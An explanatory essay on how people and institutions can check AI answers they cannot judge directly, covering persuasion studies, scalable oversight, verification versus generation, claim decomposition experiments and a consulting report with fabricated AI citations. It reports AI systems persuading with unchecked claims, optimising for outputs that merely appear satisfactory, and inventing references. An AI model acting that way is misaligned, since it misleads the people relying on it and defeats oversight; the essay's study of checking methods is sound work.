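# Checking the Work of AI Systems That Know More Than Their Evaluators

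## What it means to check an answer that nobody can judge directly

AI systems now answer questions that the people asking could not have settled themselves, such as how a tax change would affect employment or whether a mathematical conjecture holds. These people usually cannot tell whether the answer is right, and on some questions no available specialist can either. One response is to ask the system for output that a less knowledgeable person, or a fairly simple computer program, can test, instead of trying to judge the conclusion as a whole. The methods for doing this come from statistics, computer science, philosophy and law.

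The problem is much older than AI. In Plato's *Charmides*, Socrates asks whether anyone can tell a real doctor from an impostor. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, calls the modern version the novice/expert problem, in which a novice must decide which of two rival experts to believe without relying on his own opinions about the subject. The philosopher John Hardwig had held that a layperson's reliance on an expert is necessarily blind. Goldman was less pessimistic, and compared the novice to a juror listening to eyewitnesses. The juror did not see the crime, but he can find out whether a witness was at the scene and how good the witness's eyesight is without having an opinion about who committed the crime. AI systems have made it urgent to know whether similar tests exist for intellectual claims.

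### Why a convincing answer is weak evidence

People who cannot test an answer tend to judge it by whether it sounds right. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) gives reason to distrust that impression. The researchers ran four experiments, with plans registered before they collected the data, covering 18,978 text conversations and 6,923 participants. In three of the experiments, each participant rated a stance on UK policy from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a persuader for a median of about 14 minutes, and then rated the stance again. The persuader was either a person or an AI system, and nobody told the participants which. A control group chatted with an AI system about a neutral topic.

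The human persuaders included 56 competitive debaters, each at least a semifinalist at a major international competition. They chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinion 8.3 percentage points further than the neutral chat did, and the AI systems moved it another 4.6 points. The AI systems also moved opinion 5.9 points further than professional canvassers from a UK fundraising firm did. In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from the same firm raised the average gift by 6.6 pence over the control group, and the AI system raised it by 21.3 pence.

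Much of this advantage seems to come from the number of claims the AI systems made, about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation. When the researchers held them to human message length and typing speed, that number fell to about 12 and their lead over the best-prepared debaters disappeared. Participants were also poor judges of accuracy. Whether they felt that their partner had lied or made things up had almost no relation to the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one). Their feeling of having learned a lot was linked as strongly to inaccurate claims as to accurate ones.

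These figures warrant some caution. An automated pipeline sorted the claims into accurate and inaccurate, and random errors in its labels would pull the correlation towards zero. The participants were paid volunteers in an online survey and had little reason to look anything up. The effect of the AI conversations also shrank from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months. A civil servant with a week and a good library may well do better, but mostly by checking claims, since reading the answer more attentively would hardly help.

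Experts can also no longer rely on bad writing to expose bad mathematics. Terence Tao, a UCLA mathematician and Fields Medal winner, told Live Science in *'Proof by intimidation'* that terrible mathematicians used to be terrible mathematical writers too, and would emphasise the wrong things. Referees could therefore set aside many bad proofs on style alone. "But AI has broken that signal," he said. In a later essay, *Mathematics in the age of AI*, Tao (2026) attributes the problem to how generative AI works. It optimises for output that appears satisfactory, so it is unusually good at finding where a measure differs from what it is meant to measure. He adds that human authors leave signs of difficulty in a proof, such as an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma, which show readers where to slow down. Polished AI text can make the hard steps look as easy as the routine ones.

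The effects are already visible in the Erdős problems database, a website that collects open mathematical problems. According to Tao, it holds dozens of AI-generated proof submissions, many of them probably correct. A substantial number have had no expert volunteer to vouch for them, and several submitters have said they are not qualified to verify the proofs themselves.

### What counts as a check

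A check is a procedure that can show that an output is wrong without requiring the checker to judge the whole conclusion or trust the system that produced it. The checker may be a person, an institution or a program.

This excludes several things people ordinarily do before relying on an answer. Asking the system whether it is sure is not a check, because the reply is only as reliable as the system. Reading the reasoning and finding it sensible is not a check either, because a fluent argument for a false conclusion will usually seem sensible to a novice too. When a procedure approves almost every answer, its approval is very little evidence that an answer is correct.

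Reputation is a better reason to trust an answer than plausibility. Goldman distinguishes being an expert from having a reputation for expertise, which requires only that people widely believe someone to be an expert. A reputation that rests on a long record of correct answers to similar questions is real evidence, but it is evidence about the source, so it can't show that this particular answer is an exception. With AI systems, a reputation may also go out of date, since a developer can replace the model behind a familiar product name. In mathematics, by contrast, the correctness of a formally verified proof no longer depends, as Tao puts it, on its author's reputation or diligence. The checking program gives the same result for the same file whether an unknown amateur or a famous laboratory submits it.

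Checks in this sense are possible for four kinds of output. The simplest is the factual sub-claim, a statement within a longer answer that a checker can assess separately. If a housing briefing gives the number of building permits a city issued last year, a clerk can compare it with the city's register without needing a view on housing policy.

A rerunnable analysis comes with its data and code, so that someone else can run it and compare results. Hackenburg and colleagues published both, and anyone with the right statistical software can recompute the 4.6-point lead over the debaters. However, they released only 24 of the transcripts, partly because many contain personal data, so outsiders cannot redo most of the fact-checking that fed into the statistics.

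Proofs and certificates suit questions with exact answers. A certificate is extra output that lets anyone confirm an answer with far less work than finding it took. Someone who doubts that 8,051 is the product of two smaller whole numbers can check by multiplying 83 by 97. Formal proofs take the same principle much further. The November 2026 proof of the Riemann Hypothesis runs to roughly 17 million lines of code, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*.

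Lastly, evaluators can check a falsifiable prediction against what happens. If a system forecasts that a river will rise above four metres by Thursday, a gauge will show whether it did, whatever anyone thought of the hydrology.

In all four cases, a failed check is more informative than a passed one. A clerk who finds a wrong number knows the briefing contains an error, but one who finds that the number is right has ruled out only one way the briefing could mislead her. The rest of the briefing is as uncertain as it was before.

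### Scalable oversight

AI researchers arrived at the same problem from the developer's side. Training a system requires someone or something to judge its outputs, which becomes harder as the system surpasses its judges. Work on this problem is called scalable oversight, a term whose meaning has shifted somewhat. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) gives both the older and newer definitions. In 2016, Dario Amodei and colleagues focused on using limited human oversight effectively during training. By 2022 the emphasis was on ability, and Anthropic's *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) defines the problem as supervising systems that may be better than their supervisors at most of the skills a task requires.

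That work, from the company that develops the Claude models, also proposed a way to study the problem before such systems exist. Researchers choose tasks on which human specialists succeed but unaided laypeople and current AI systems fail. They then test how well laypeople do with an AI system's help, using the specialists' knowledge to score them. In a first trial, participants chatted with an unreliable AI assistant while answering questions from a broad academic exam and timed questions about long texts. They did substantially better than the assistant alone and better than they had done without it. The result is encouraging, but these tests had answer keys, and a ministry that asks about next year's road deaths has no key to check the answer against.

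In 2018 and 2019, researchers proposed giving the weaker overseer more computing power or having capable systems debate each other in front of it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* lists both proposals but cautions that they might not scale to superhuman systems. Bodkin and colleagues report progress in limited scenarios but no documented case of a leading AI company using such protocols in production. People deciding today whether to rely on an answer can borrow these ideas, but they cannot assume that the developer has already applied them.

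Lukas Finnveden extends the idea from training to public belief in *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), written for the research organisation Forethought. He asks how good AI is at persuading people of true things compared with persuading them of anything at all. Better oversight methods could widen that difference. People could grow more sceptical of unsupported AI statements and still believe those that come with a "spot-checked decomposed argument", in which the system breaks its case into small steps and a checker examines a sample of them. If false conclusions need at least one false step, they should fail these checks more often than true ones.

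How much more often depends on how many steps are false. If one of a hundred steps is false and the conclusion depends on it, a checker who examines twenty at random will miss it four times out of five. Finnveden treats the matter as open and calls for experiments on which arguments and decompositions help people reach the truth, including trials in which one team makes an AI system as subtly misleading as it can. He also suspects that the results may differ between technical questions, such as whether code contains a backdoor, and politically charged ones.

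By 2026 Forethought was asking what would limit epistemic tools once AI systems could do most of the work of building them. *AI for AI for Epistemics* argues that model quality and developer effort will matter less, but that computing power, trust and "ground truth" (an independent signal of whether an output is correct) will still be constraints. Forecasting has such a signal because forecasts can be compared with what happens. Conceptual work has hardly any, and a system that learns from what people find helpful may learn to persuade them instead. Forethought adds that misplaced early trust could perpetuate itself, which it calls trust lock-in. If this is right, as AI advice gets cheaper and better, there will be fewer checks for each answer that needs one.

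### An invented case: a lower urban speed limit

This case and its figures are invented. A transport ministry asks an AI system whether to cut the default urban speed limit from 50 to 30 km/h. The system recommends the cut and gives the following reasoning. There are 600 urban road deaths a year. The lower limit would reduce mean speed from 45 to 42.5 km/h. Deaths vary with the fourth power of mean speed, and since (42.5/45)⁴ is about 0.80, they would fall by about 20%, or 120 a year. Drivers and passengers would spend 60 million more hours travelling each year. At 10 euros an hour, that would cost 600 million euros, or 5 million euros per death prevented.

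No official at the ministry can say offhand whether this is right. Taken apart, however, the answer contains pieces of quite different kinds.

| Part of the invented answer | Kind of check it admits | What the checker would do |
|---|---|---|
| 600 urban road deaths a year | Sub-claim | Compare with the official casualty register |
| Mean speed is now 45 km/h | Sub-claim | Compare with roadside measurements |
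| Mean speed will fall to 42.5 km/h | Prediction | Measure again after the change |
| Deaths vary with the fourth power of mean speed | Sub-claim and rerunnable analysis | Look up the cited studies and re-estimate the exponent from their data |
| The assumptions imply about 20%, 120 deaths and 5 million euros | Proof | Verify the arithmetic, by hand or by program |
| 60 million extra travel hours | Rerunnable analysis | Run the traffic model with its data and code |
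| 120 fewer deaths a year | Prediction | Count deaths in the years that follow |
| An hour is worth 10 euros | Sub-claim, in part | Confirm that official guidance uses this value |
| The ministry should cut the limit | None of the four | Weigh the costs and benefits and decide |

Two of these rows involve a judgement that no register or program can supply. Official guidance may set the value of an hour at 10 euros, but a citizen may still think the guidance is wrong. No measurement can determine whether a country should spend 5 million euros to prevent a death. The answer could also pass every available check and still mislead by leaving out something that would change the ministry's mind, such as an effect on injuries or on bus services.

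The checks also differ greatly in how much work they take. An official could verify the death toll and the arithmetic in an afternoon. Rerunning the traffic model might take a specialist a few weeks if the system has supplied the code. The fall in mean speed is even harder to check, because nobody can measure it until the limit has changed, unless the ministry first tries the lower limit in one city.

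## Deciding whether a claim is easier to check than to produce

Anyone who relies on an AI system's answer should sort its claims by how hard they are to check before checking any of them. Some claims take minutes to confirm, even though finding them took enormous computing power. Others take at least as long to check as to produce, and someone who starts with those can spend a month and learn very little.

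### Problems whose answers are quick to confirm

Computer science has the most exact account of the difference between producing an answer and checking it. Scientific American illustrates it with an author who wants a book tour that visits every city on a list without exceeding a travel budget. With 20 cities there are about 2.4 billion billion possible orders, and a computer that tried a billion every second would need 77 years. Cleverer methods are far faster, but nobody knows one that stays fast in every case as the list grows. To check a proposed route, the author only has to confirm that it includes every city and that the 21 fares add up to no more than the budget.

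The class NP consists of yes-or-no problems for which every yes answer has some evidence, such as a route, that a computer can check in polynomial time. Polynomial time means that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. The class P consists of the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time without being given any evidence. Stephen Cook and Leonid Levin independently formulated the question of whether P and NP differ in 1971. Most computer scientists expect that they do, but, according to the Clay Mathematics Institute's *P vs NP*, nobody has proved that any of the NP problems that appear hard to solve is as hard as it appears.

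The definition of NP guarantees short evidence only for yes answers. If the agent reports that no route fits the budget, there may be no short proof for the author to check. The same problem arises if the agent claims to have found the cheapest route, because the author can easily confirm that it costs 4,000 euros but may have to repeat the whole search to rule out a cheaper one. This matters for policy advice. Confirming that a budget balances is much easier than confirming that it is optimal, and advisers often claim that an option is the best one or that there is no alternative.

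### The dispute over whether checking is easier in general

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, objects that people draw too much comfort from NP. This class of problems is defined by having solutions that are easy to verify, so it shows only that verification is easier than generation where verification is easy. His counterexample is a computer program that halts, meaning that it finishes instead of running forever. Anyone can write one, such as a program that prints a word and stops, but checking whether a program halts is impossible in general. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this for every program.

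Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, had argued in a dispute with Eliezer Yudkowsky that verification is much easier than generation in practically every field of research and development. Computer scientists recognise good papers that they could not have written, and a buyer can test a chip without being able to build one. Christiano replied to the halting example that someone who wants a program that halts can refuse any program whose behaviour is unclear and ask for a simpler one. Similarly, a customer who orders a pile of sand more than six inches tall, and receives one that exceeds six inches by less than a hair's breadth, can ask for more sand instead of finding a better ruler.

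AI critics can also help people check work. Jan Leike, who researches the oversight of AI systems, points out in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* that people are poor at finding every bug in a large program. When an AI system shows them a suspected bug, they can much more easily tell whether it is real.

Wentworth (2024), in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, replies with examples from his own house. He believes that if he thoroughly researched a random object, such as his chair or refrigerator, he would usually find that it made his life worse in ways he had never noticed and would have paid to avoid. For example, a badly placed screen makes his neck sore only hours later, and it takes him some effort to work out why. Since buyers overlook such flaws, manufacturers have little reason to fix them. Buyers can easily check some properties of a chair, but rarely all the ones that matter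 to them.

Commenters under the essay objected that Wentworth had changed the subject. They argued that Christiano's claim compares checking with producing, and that a buyer who overlooks the flaws in a chair would be unlikely to build a better one. Another commenter supported Wentworth with a list of inventions, including zeppelins and hydrogenated vegetable oil, whose faults people recognised only after building and selling them.

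Deliberate deception makes checking harder, because a deceiver can put all their effort into hiding one flaw while the checker has to look everywhere. Even honest errors can be hard to find. Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof that four colours are enough for any map stood for eleven years before anyone found the mistake.

Christiano is probably right that checking usually takes less work than producing. But a relative saving may not be enough for someone deciding whether to rely on an answer, since a check that takes a tenth as long as a ten-year study still takes a year. A separate problem, as in Wentworth's chair example, is that a buyer can test every property he thinks of and miss the one that hurts him. It therefore makes more sense to consider each claim separately and ask how much time and effort the check would take in absolute terms.

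### Five questions for sorting claims

Jason Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* lists five properties that make it easy to train AI on a task: people agree on what a good solution is, they can test any solution within seconds, they can test many at once, the test result closely tracks real quality, and they can rank solutions from better to worse. A ministry checking one recommendation doesn't need to test thousands of answers at once, but it may lack access to the data, a problem Wei's list does not cover. Five somewhat different questions suit empirical and policy claims better.

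A claim is easier to check when there is an agreed standard of correctness, meaning that people who disagree about the conclusion would accept the same evidence about the claim. Government and opposition normally both accept the statistics office's unemployment rate, but they will not agree on whether a training scheme "was a success" until someone defines success. Rewriting the claim as "at least 60% of participants had a job a year later" makes it checkable but narrower, and the checker should remember what the rewriting left out.

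Checking a claim requires access to the evidence. A journalist may be unable to check a claim about confidential tax records, even if the standard for judging it is clear. Access also depends on skill, since a published dataset is of little use to an official who cannot run the software needed to analyze it.

A claim is easier to check if a single counterexample would refute it. Suppose an AI system claims that every town that has closed its centre to cars has lost shops. Anyone with a motive to disprove this can look for a town that closed its centre and lost none, and the checker only has to confirm what they find. Claims about averages can't be refuted this way, because towns can lose shops on average even if one of them loses none.

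How long until the result is known? Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, put this delay at the centre of an economic theory of AI. In their model, the cost of verifying a task is

cost to verify = w × t / S

where w is the wage of the human verifier, t is the time until the truth about the outcome emerges, and S is the verifier's stock of experience. A compiler reports some programming errors in milliseconds, while a venture capitalist may wait years to learn whether an investment was sound. Experience shortens the wait, because an expert can anticipate some outcomes, but experts also charge more. If their pay rises faster than their speed, expert checks become more expensive overall.

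The formula is an assumption, and the paper offers no data to test it. Taken literally, it counts ten years of waiting the same as ten years of work. Catalini and colleagues justify this by saying that the verifier remains responsible for any undetected error during that time, but this is truer of an insurer than of a clerk. The formula is still a useful reminder that a check can take very little labour and come too late to help.

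What does a check cost compared with the loss from error? Let p be the probability that the claim is wrong, d the probability that the check would reveal the error, L the loss from acting on it, and c the cost of the check. Checking is worthwhile when

p × d × L > c

In the invented speed-limit case, suppose the ministry thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that the traffic model is badly wrong, and acting on the error would waste 20 million euros. A specialist could check the model in three weeks for 15,000 euros, with an even chance of finding the error. The check is worth 0.1 × 0.5 × 20 million, or 1 million euros. Either probability could be ten times too high and the check would still be worth doing. However, c should also include the harm from waiting. If the advice is right that the lower limit prevents 120 deaths a year, a three-week delay would lead to about seven deaths. The ministry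 could avoid most of that delay by running the check while its lawyers draft the regulation.

The table applies the five questions to eight invented claims.

| Claim | Agreed standard? | Evidence accessible? | Can one counterexample refute it? | When is the result known? | Cost of a check against the loss from error | Easier to check than to produce? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment was 5.2% in March | Yes | Yes, published | Yes, the official figure | Now | Minutes, almost always worth it | Yes |
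| This timetable gets every pupil to school with 40 buses | Yes | Yes | Yes, one pupil left behind | Now | An hour with a program, small against the loss | Yes |
| The tax website has no security holes | Mostly | Only with access to the code | Yes, one working attack | Perhaps never for certain | High, but so is the loss from a break-in | To refute, given an attack; not to confirm |
| This review covers every relevant medical trial | Once someone defines "relevant" | Published trials only | Yes, one missing trial | Now | Minutes with a list of trials, weeks without one | Only with a list |
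| The training scheme raised employment by 3 points | Partly, since experts dispute methods | Often confidential | No | After weeks of analysis | Weeks of expert work, worth it for a large scheme | Somewhat, if data and code are supplied |
| No other split of the health budget would save more lives | Only within an agreed model | Partly | Yes, one better split | Now in the model, years later in practice | Can approach the cost of the original search | Usually not |
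| Electricity demand will be 30% higher in ten years | Yes | Not yet | Yes, the outcome | In ten years | Very low, but too late for today's decision | Yes, but too late |
| Inheritance tax is unjust | No | No data would settle it | No | Never | No check to price | No |

The budget row has exceptions. Some allocation problems, including linear programs, have certificates that prove no better solution exists. The claim in the inheritance tax row depends on values, so more data would not make it checkable.

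Wei predicts that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify, because developers can train systems effectively on such tasks. If he is right, AI systems will become most reliable on claims like those at the top of the table. A ministry that finds a system's statistics correct a hundred times in a row should not conclude that the system's estimates of a policy's effects are equally good.

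### Total cost as well as difficulty

Even when each claim is easy to check, there can be too many to check them all. In the invented case, spending three weeks of a specialist's time on one decision about speed limits is reasonable. But if the ministry asked for 200 such recommendations a year, the AI system could write them all in a day, while checking them would take 600 weeks, or about thirteen specialists working full-time.

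In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied this problem at a mid-sized software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told its engineers to use AI to double their output within twelve months, measured by the number of merged pull requests. A pull request is a package of code changes that a programmer submits for review before the changes enter the product. The researchers analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

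The company roughly reached its target in the tenth month. Total volume grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so each had about twice as much to review. The share of pull requests reviewed by a human fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that received an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. The share on which a human reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved roughly twice as many without comment as before.

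It is less clear whether this did any harm. The proportion of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, and programmers were no more likely to follow AI-authored changes with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and his colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but note that these measures miss many defects and reveal little about whether the code will be hard to maintain in five years. The automated reviewers may have done the job well, or slower problems may not have surfaced yet. The study also covers a single company with unlimited AI budgets, and because the data are proprietary, outsiders can read the analysis code but cannot rerun the study. Even so, the figures are hard to reconcile with the common assurance that a human will always look over the work.

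Academic publishing may be heading the same way. Kostakos (2026), in *Ignore the Writing*, argues that one author can now generate more plausible-looking manuscripts in a weekend than a conference subcommittee can read in a reviewing cycle. Kostakos expects AI systems to eventually write and review the papers, and proposes that reviewers largely disregard the prose. The paper offers a forecast and a proposal, without measurements like those that He and colleagues collected.

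Catalini and colleagues extend the problem to the whole economy. They argue that useful AI will be limited by the human capacity to verify its work, since computing power keeps making the work itself cheaper. In their model, a task is safe to hand over only if the machine does it for less than a human wage and a human can verify the result for less than the verification budget, the most that anyone will pay for the check. They call the tasks that meet only the first condition the runaway risk zone. Firms will often automate these anyway, because other people bear much of the loss when something goes wrong. Using AI to check AI lowers the apparent cost, but if both systems have the same blind spots, the checker will approve the errors it should catch. How quickly the gap between output and checking will grow is an empirical question.

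### When refuting costs more than claiming

Some claims are harder to check than to produce, the reverse of the imbalance in NP. Wei cites Brandolini's law, an internet adage that refuting nonsense takes ten times as much energy as producing it. His own example is a diet of only bison and broccoli. Anyone can propose it in a sentence, but finding out whether it benefits the general population would take years.

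Quantity has a similar effect even when each claim is easy to check. At ten minutes a claim, a listener would need more than six hours to check the roughly 37 claims that Hackenburg and colleagues' AI persuaders made in a typical 14-minute conversation. Most people will not do this, so a persuader can include a few false claims with little risk of being caught.

This imbalance depends partly on who has the burden of proof. The speaker has the advantage if the listener must accept every claim he cannot refute, but if the listener may set aside any claim that comes without a check he can use, the speaker has to supply one. Christiano's reply about halting programs relies on the same rule.

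An evaluator might check a statistic against the exact table in the official register, and an estimate against the data and code. Evaluators can also make checking easier by preparing for it. Wei observes that an answer key makes a competition problem trivial to mark, and that a good set of tests spares people from reading code. In *Writing literature reviews with AI* (2026), researchers selected a set of papers and had an AI system write a review based on them. The review looked competent at first, but the researchers could tell that it left out eleven of the papers because they had their own list. Someone with only the finished review would have had to search the literature to find out that anything was missing.

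Producers will not always volunteer such material. Catalini and colleagues expect them to spend too little on verification as long as they bear only part of the loss from errors. They recommend strict liability, compulsory insurance and mandatory audit trails (records of what a system did and which data it used). These measures would give producers a financial reason to make their output checkable, but they would also raise the price of AI services, at least at first. A liability rule also does little good when the harm takes twenty years to appear.

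Shifting the burden to producers has limits even when they cooperate. Producers tend to write tests that their own work passes, so the checker should choose at least some of the tests. Someone still has to open the sources and run the code, since an unchecked citation proves nothing. The rule will also reject some true claims. An experienced nurse may correctly sense that a ward is unsafe without being able to document why, and the hospital would be wrong to ignore her. It is easier to be strict with AI systems because they can usually produce supporting material with very little extra work.

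## Splitting an answer into factual claims and checking each one

A long answer usually contains some statements that are true, some that are false and some that no evidence could settle, so a single verdict on the whole answer is of little use. Fact-checkers therefore split the answer into sub-claims, check each one against evidence and combine the results. Computer scientists call this decompose-then-verify. A civil servant can do it with a spreadsheet, but most measurements of how well it works come from experiments in which AI systems do both the splitting and the checking.

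### From a sentence to a list of verdicts

In *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues, 2026), an AI system extracts sub-claims from one sentence at a time, in four steps. Suppose the invented speed-limit report describes Norvik, also an invented town, and continues, "It lowered its limit in 2019, and deaths fell by a quarter as a result." The system first checks whether evidence could confirm or refute anything in the sentence. It would keep this one and drop a sentence such as "road safety is everyone's business."

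The system then rewrites the sentence so that a reader can understand it alone. "It" becomes "Norvik", and "its limit" becomes "its default urban speed limit". The system may use only the original question and the two sentences on either side to do this. The example doesn't give the years for the fall in deaths. If the nearby text doesn't give them either, the checker should mark that part as too unclear to check, because if it guessed the years, it would be testing a claim that isn't in the report.

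The system next writes down the relations between the parts, such as cause, time order or who said what, because splitting easily loses them. It then splits the example into three sub-claims: Norvik lowered its default limit in 2019, road deaths there fell by a quarter, and the lower limit caused the fall. Without the causal relation, it would produce only the first two, which could both be true even if deaths fell because a bypass opened.

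Magomere and colleagues want every sub-claim to follow from the original sentence, be testable, make sense on its own and be a suitable size for whoever checks it. Together, the sub-claims should cover everything checkable in the sentence. A missing sub-claim is easy to overlook because nothing in the list shows that it is missing.

AI systems already split simple prose into claims well. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026), two of the researchers checked 410 sub-claims that Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash had extracted from 15 AI-written answers about people, chemical elements, scientific laws, nerves and mountains. All but one of the sub-claims matched what the answer said, 397 made sense on their own, and only three claims were missing. A policy report full of conditions and exceptions would be harder to split.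 The audit also did not test whether the sub-claims were true. In the full study, an AI grader compared the claims with Wikipedia and marked between 65% and 79% of them correct, depending on the model and the subject.

The checker then looks for evidence on each sub-claim. For Norvik, this would be the council's decision, the casualty register and a study that compares the town with similar ones. The checker decides whether the evidence supports the sub-claim, contradicts it or is insufficient. "Insufficient" should be kept separate from "false", because a checker who merges the two will reject true claims that are poorly documented.

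Bouchard and colleagues also tested a signal that takes fewer resources to produce. They asked the same AI system the same question ten more times and measured how much the new answers agreed with each claim in the first. When they dropped the half of the claims with the least agreement, the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Flash's biographies rose from 72% to about 90%. This signal can help a checker decide where to look first, but it can't replace checking, because an error that the system repeats every time will pass.

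### Combining the verdicts

The usual rule is that a claim holds only if all its sub-claims hold. This suits a chain of reasoning in which each step depends on the one before, but it is stricter than it looks. If a conclusion needs ten links, each with a 95% chance of being right, and the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are right is

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

A checker who is 95% confident of each link in a ten-link chain still has about a 40% chance of accepting a broken chain if the errors are independent. If all ten links rest on the same dataset, they may all be right or all be wrong together, and the chance could be as low as 5%. If no two errors ever occur in the same chain, it rises to 50%.

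In the GPT-4o biographies that Bouchard and colleagues collected, the grader marked 79% of claims correct but only 53% of sentences. The study's answers averaged about five claims per sentence, so if errors were independent, only about 31% of sentences would have been correct. The errors therefore probably clustered in the same sentences, although the comparison is rough because the researchers excluded subjective claims from the 79% figure but not from the 53% figure.

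The all-must-hold rule doesn't work for a whole report. A report with 200 claims, each 95% likely to be true, will contain about ten false ones on average and will almost never be free of error. Many of its claims also support the conclusion independently. If three separate studies find that lower limits save lives, the conclusion can still hold if one of them is wrong. Bouchard and colleagues compared scoring a whole answer by the average confidence in its claims with scoring it by the confidence in its weakest claim. The average predicted overall accuracy better, but they note that the weakest claim may be the better guide where one unsupported statement could do serious harm.

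### When splitting helps

Small claims are easier to judge consistently. In another test by Bouchard and colleagues, two AI graders agreed on 89% to 92% of single claims but on only 82% to 85% of sentences. Experiments have given conflicting results on whether splitting a claim also leads to a better verdict on the claim as a whole.

Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, attribute much of the conflict to how the evidence is arranged. They split 399 complex claims from Twitter posts about five breaking news events into 1,169 sub-claims. Each claim came with news articles from within two days of the event. Doctoral students labelled every sub-claim true, false or unverified, and highlighted the sentences that justified the label. The students could neither confirm nor refute about a third of the sub-claims.

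The researchers then asked an AI model, Qwen3-14B, to judge the original claims, and varied what they gave it. The scores below are macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives equal weight to performance on true claims and on false ones.

| What the model received | Score |
|---|---|
| The whole claim with all its evidence | 0.564 |
| Sub-claims with correct verdicts, and all the evidence repeated after each | 0.587 |
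| Sub-claims with correct verdicts, each with only its own evidence | 0.627 |
| Sub-claims without verdicts, each with only its own evidence | 0.549 |
| Sub-claims with the model's own verdicts, each with only its own evidence | 0.596 |
| Sub-claims with the model's own verdicts, and all the evidence repeated after each | 0.434 |

Splitting helped most, with a score of 0.627, when each sub-claim came with its own evidence and a correct verdict. People had supplied both, so that score is a best case. When the model relied on its own verdicts, most of the gain remained if each sub-claim had its own evidence, but the score fell far below that of the unsplit claim if the same evidence was repeated for every sub-claim. Akhter and colleagues also tested repeated evidence, without verdicts, on 1,181 claims from a larger fact-checking collection, and splitting reduced the score from 0.755 to 0.688.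 On 163 claims about COVID-19, it made little difference.

Akhter and colleagues also argue that a checker does less damage by marking a claim "unverified" when unsure than by guessing. This is plausible, but their figures give it little support. A second model left 35% of sub-claims undecided, compared with Qwen's 16%. Using it gave a slightly lower final score with matched evidence (0.584 against 0.596), and its results varied widely between runs.

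Even with good evidence, splitting a claim can lose information. Zheng and Lee (2025), in *Reasoning-CV*, ran the same verifier, Minicheck-7B, on whole claims and on split ones. Splitting lowered its average score over five test sets from 73.3 to 65.7. The score dropped by 4 points on claims that link two pieces of evidence, 10 on claims that link three, and 14 on claims that link four. An invented example shows how this could happen. "The mayor who closed the bridge later ran for parliament" splits into "a mayor closed the bridge" and "a mayor ran for parliament", and both can be true of different mayors. Zheng and Lee's own example is a claim that Cristiano Ronaldo and his team lost all their international matches. GPT-4o split it into "Cristiano Ronaldo has a team" and the original claim, which added a trivial statement and left the hard one whole.

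How finely should a checker split? Lu, Ziems and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification*, measure the size of a claim as

atomicity = log₂(number of separate facts)

A claim's atomicity is 0 if it contains one fact, 1 if it contains two, and 2 if it contains four. Researchers built claims of six sizes, from part of a fact to sixteen facts, and gave them to three AI verifiers. The size at which a verifier was most confident depended on the verifier and on how it checked claims. When they could consult retrieved passages, Meta's Llama 3 8B was most confident checking one fact at a time, and a version of Google's T5 was most confident checking four.

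Lu and colleagues then trained a splitter to produce claims of whatever size made the verifier more confident. On claims of two and four facts from the AI search engine Perplexity, accuracy improved by an average of 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1. On claims from ChatGPT, the verifier also became more confident, but they call the gain in accuracy negligible. In their detailed results, accuracy on ChatGPT claims with four facts was lower than with any of the four rival splitters. An AI verifier's confidence is therefore a poor substitute for testing its verdicts against known answers.

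Magomere and colleagues trained their splitter to improve both the verifier's accuracy and the quality of the sub-claims. It produced an average of about 8 sub-claims per input and scored 71.8 out of 100. An older method, FActScore, produced about 23 and scored 65.5, while the splitter from Lu and colleagues produced fewer than 2 and scored 65.9, though with a different verifier. A moderate number of sub-claims seems to work best, but splitting still works poorly on long texts. On a set of long answers from Microsoft's Copilot, balanced accuracy with three established splitters was 50% to 52%, and guessing would give 50%.

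Most of the models in these experiments are small by current standards, and Lu and colleagues cite earlier work in which splitting helped weak verifiers more than strong ones, so it may improve accuracy less for a frontier system or a careful official. It still gives them a record, which a colleague can inspect, of which statement failed and on what evidence. Akhter and colleagues note that nobody has established whether such records help human fact-checkers or just give them more to read. For an official who tries splitting, the experiments suggest noting the exact page or table beside each sub-claim, splitting no further than the evidence requires, and rereading the original sentence before judging it.

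### Checking a claim against its cited source

AI systems often attach citations to their claims, so the checker doesn't have to search for evidence. The checker must still verify that each source exists, supports the claim, and is reliable.

In July 2025, the Australian government published a report on the IT system that automates penalties for welfare recipients. It had paid the consulting firm Deloitte A$440,000 to write it. Christopher Rudge, a law lecturer at the University of Sydney, found more than a dozen fabricated points attributed to his colleagues, according to Accounting Times. The Nightly's *Law lecturer Christopher Rudge slams Deloitte's government-funded report written with AI* reports that he also found invented quotations, a misspelled judge's name and advice that was inconsistent with the research it cited. The Australian Financial Review broke the story. Deloitte then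 replaced the report with a version that deleted more than a dozen non-existent references and footnotes, according to RealKM's *Deloitte AI report* (2025).

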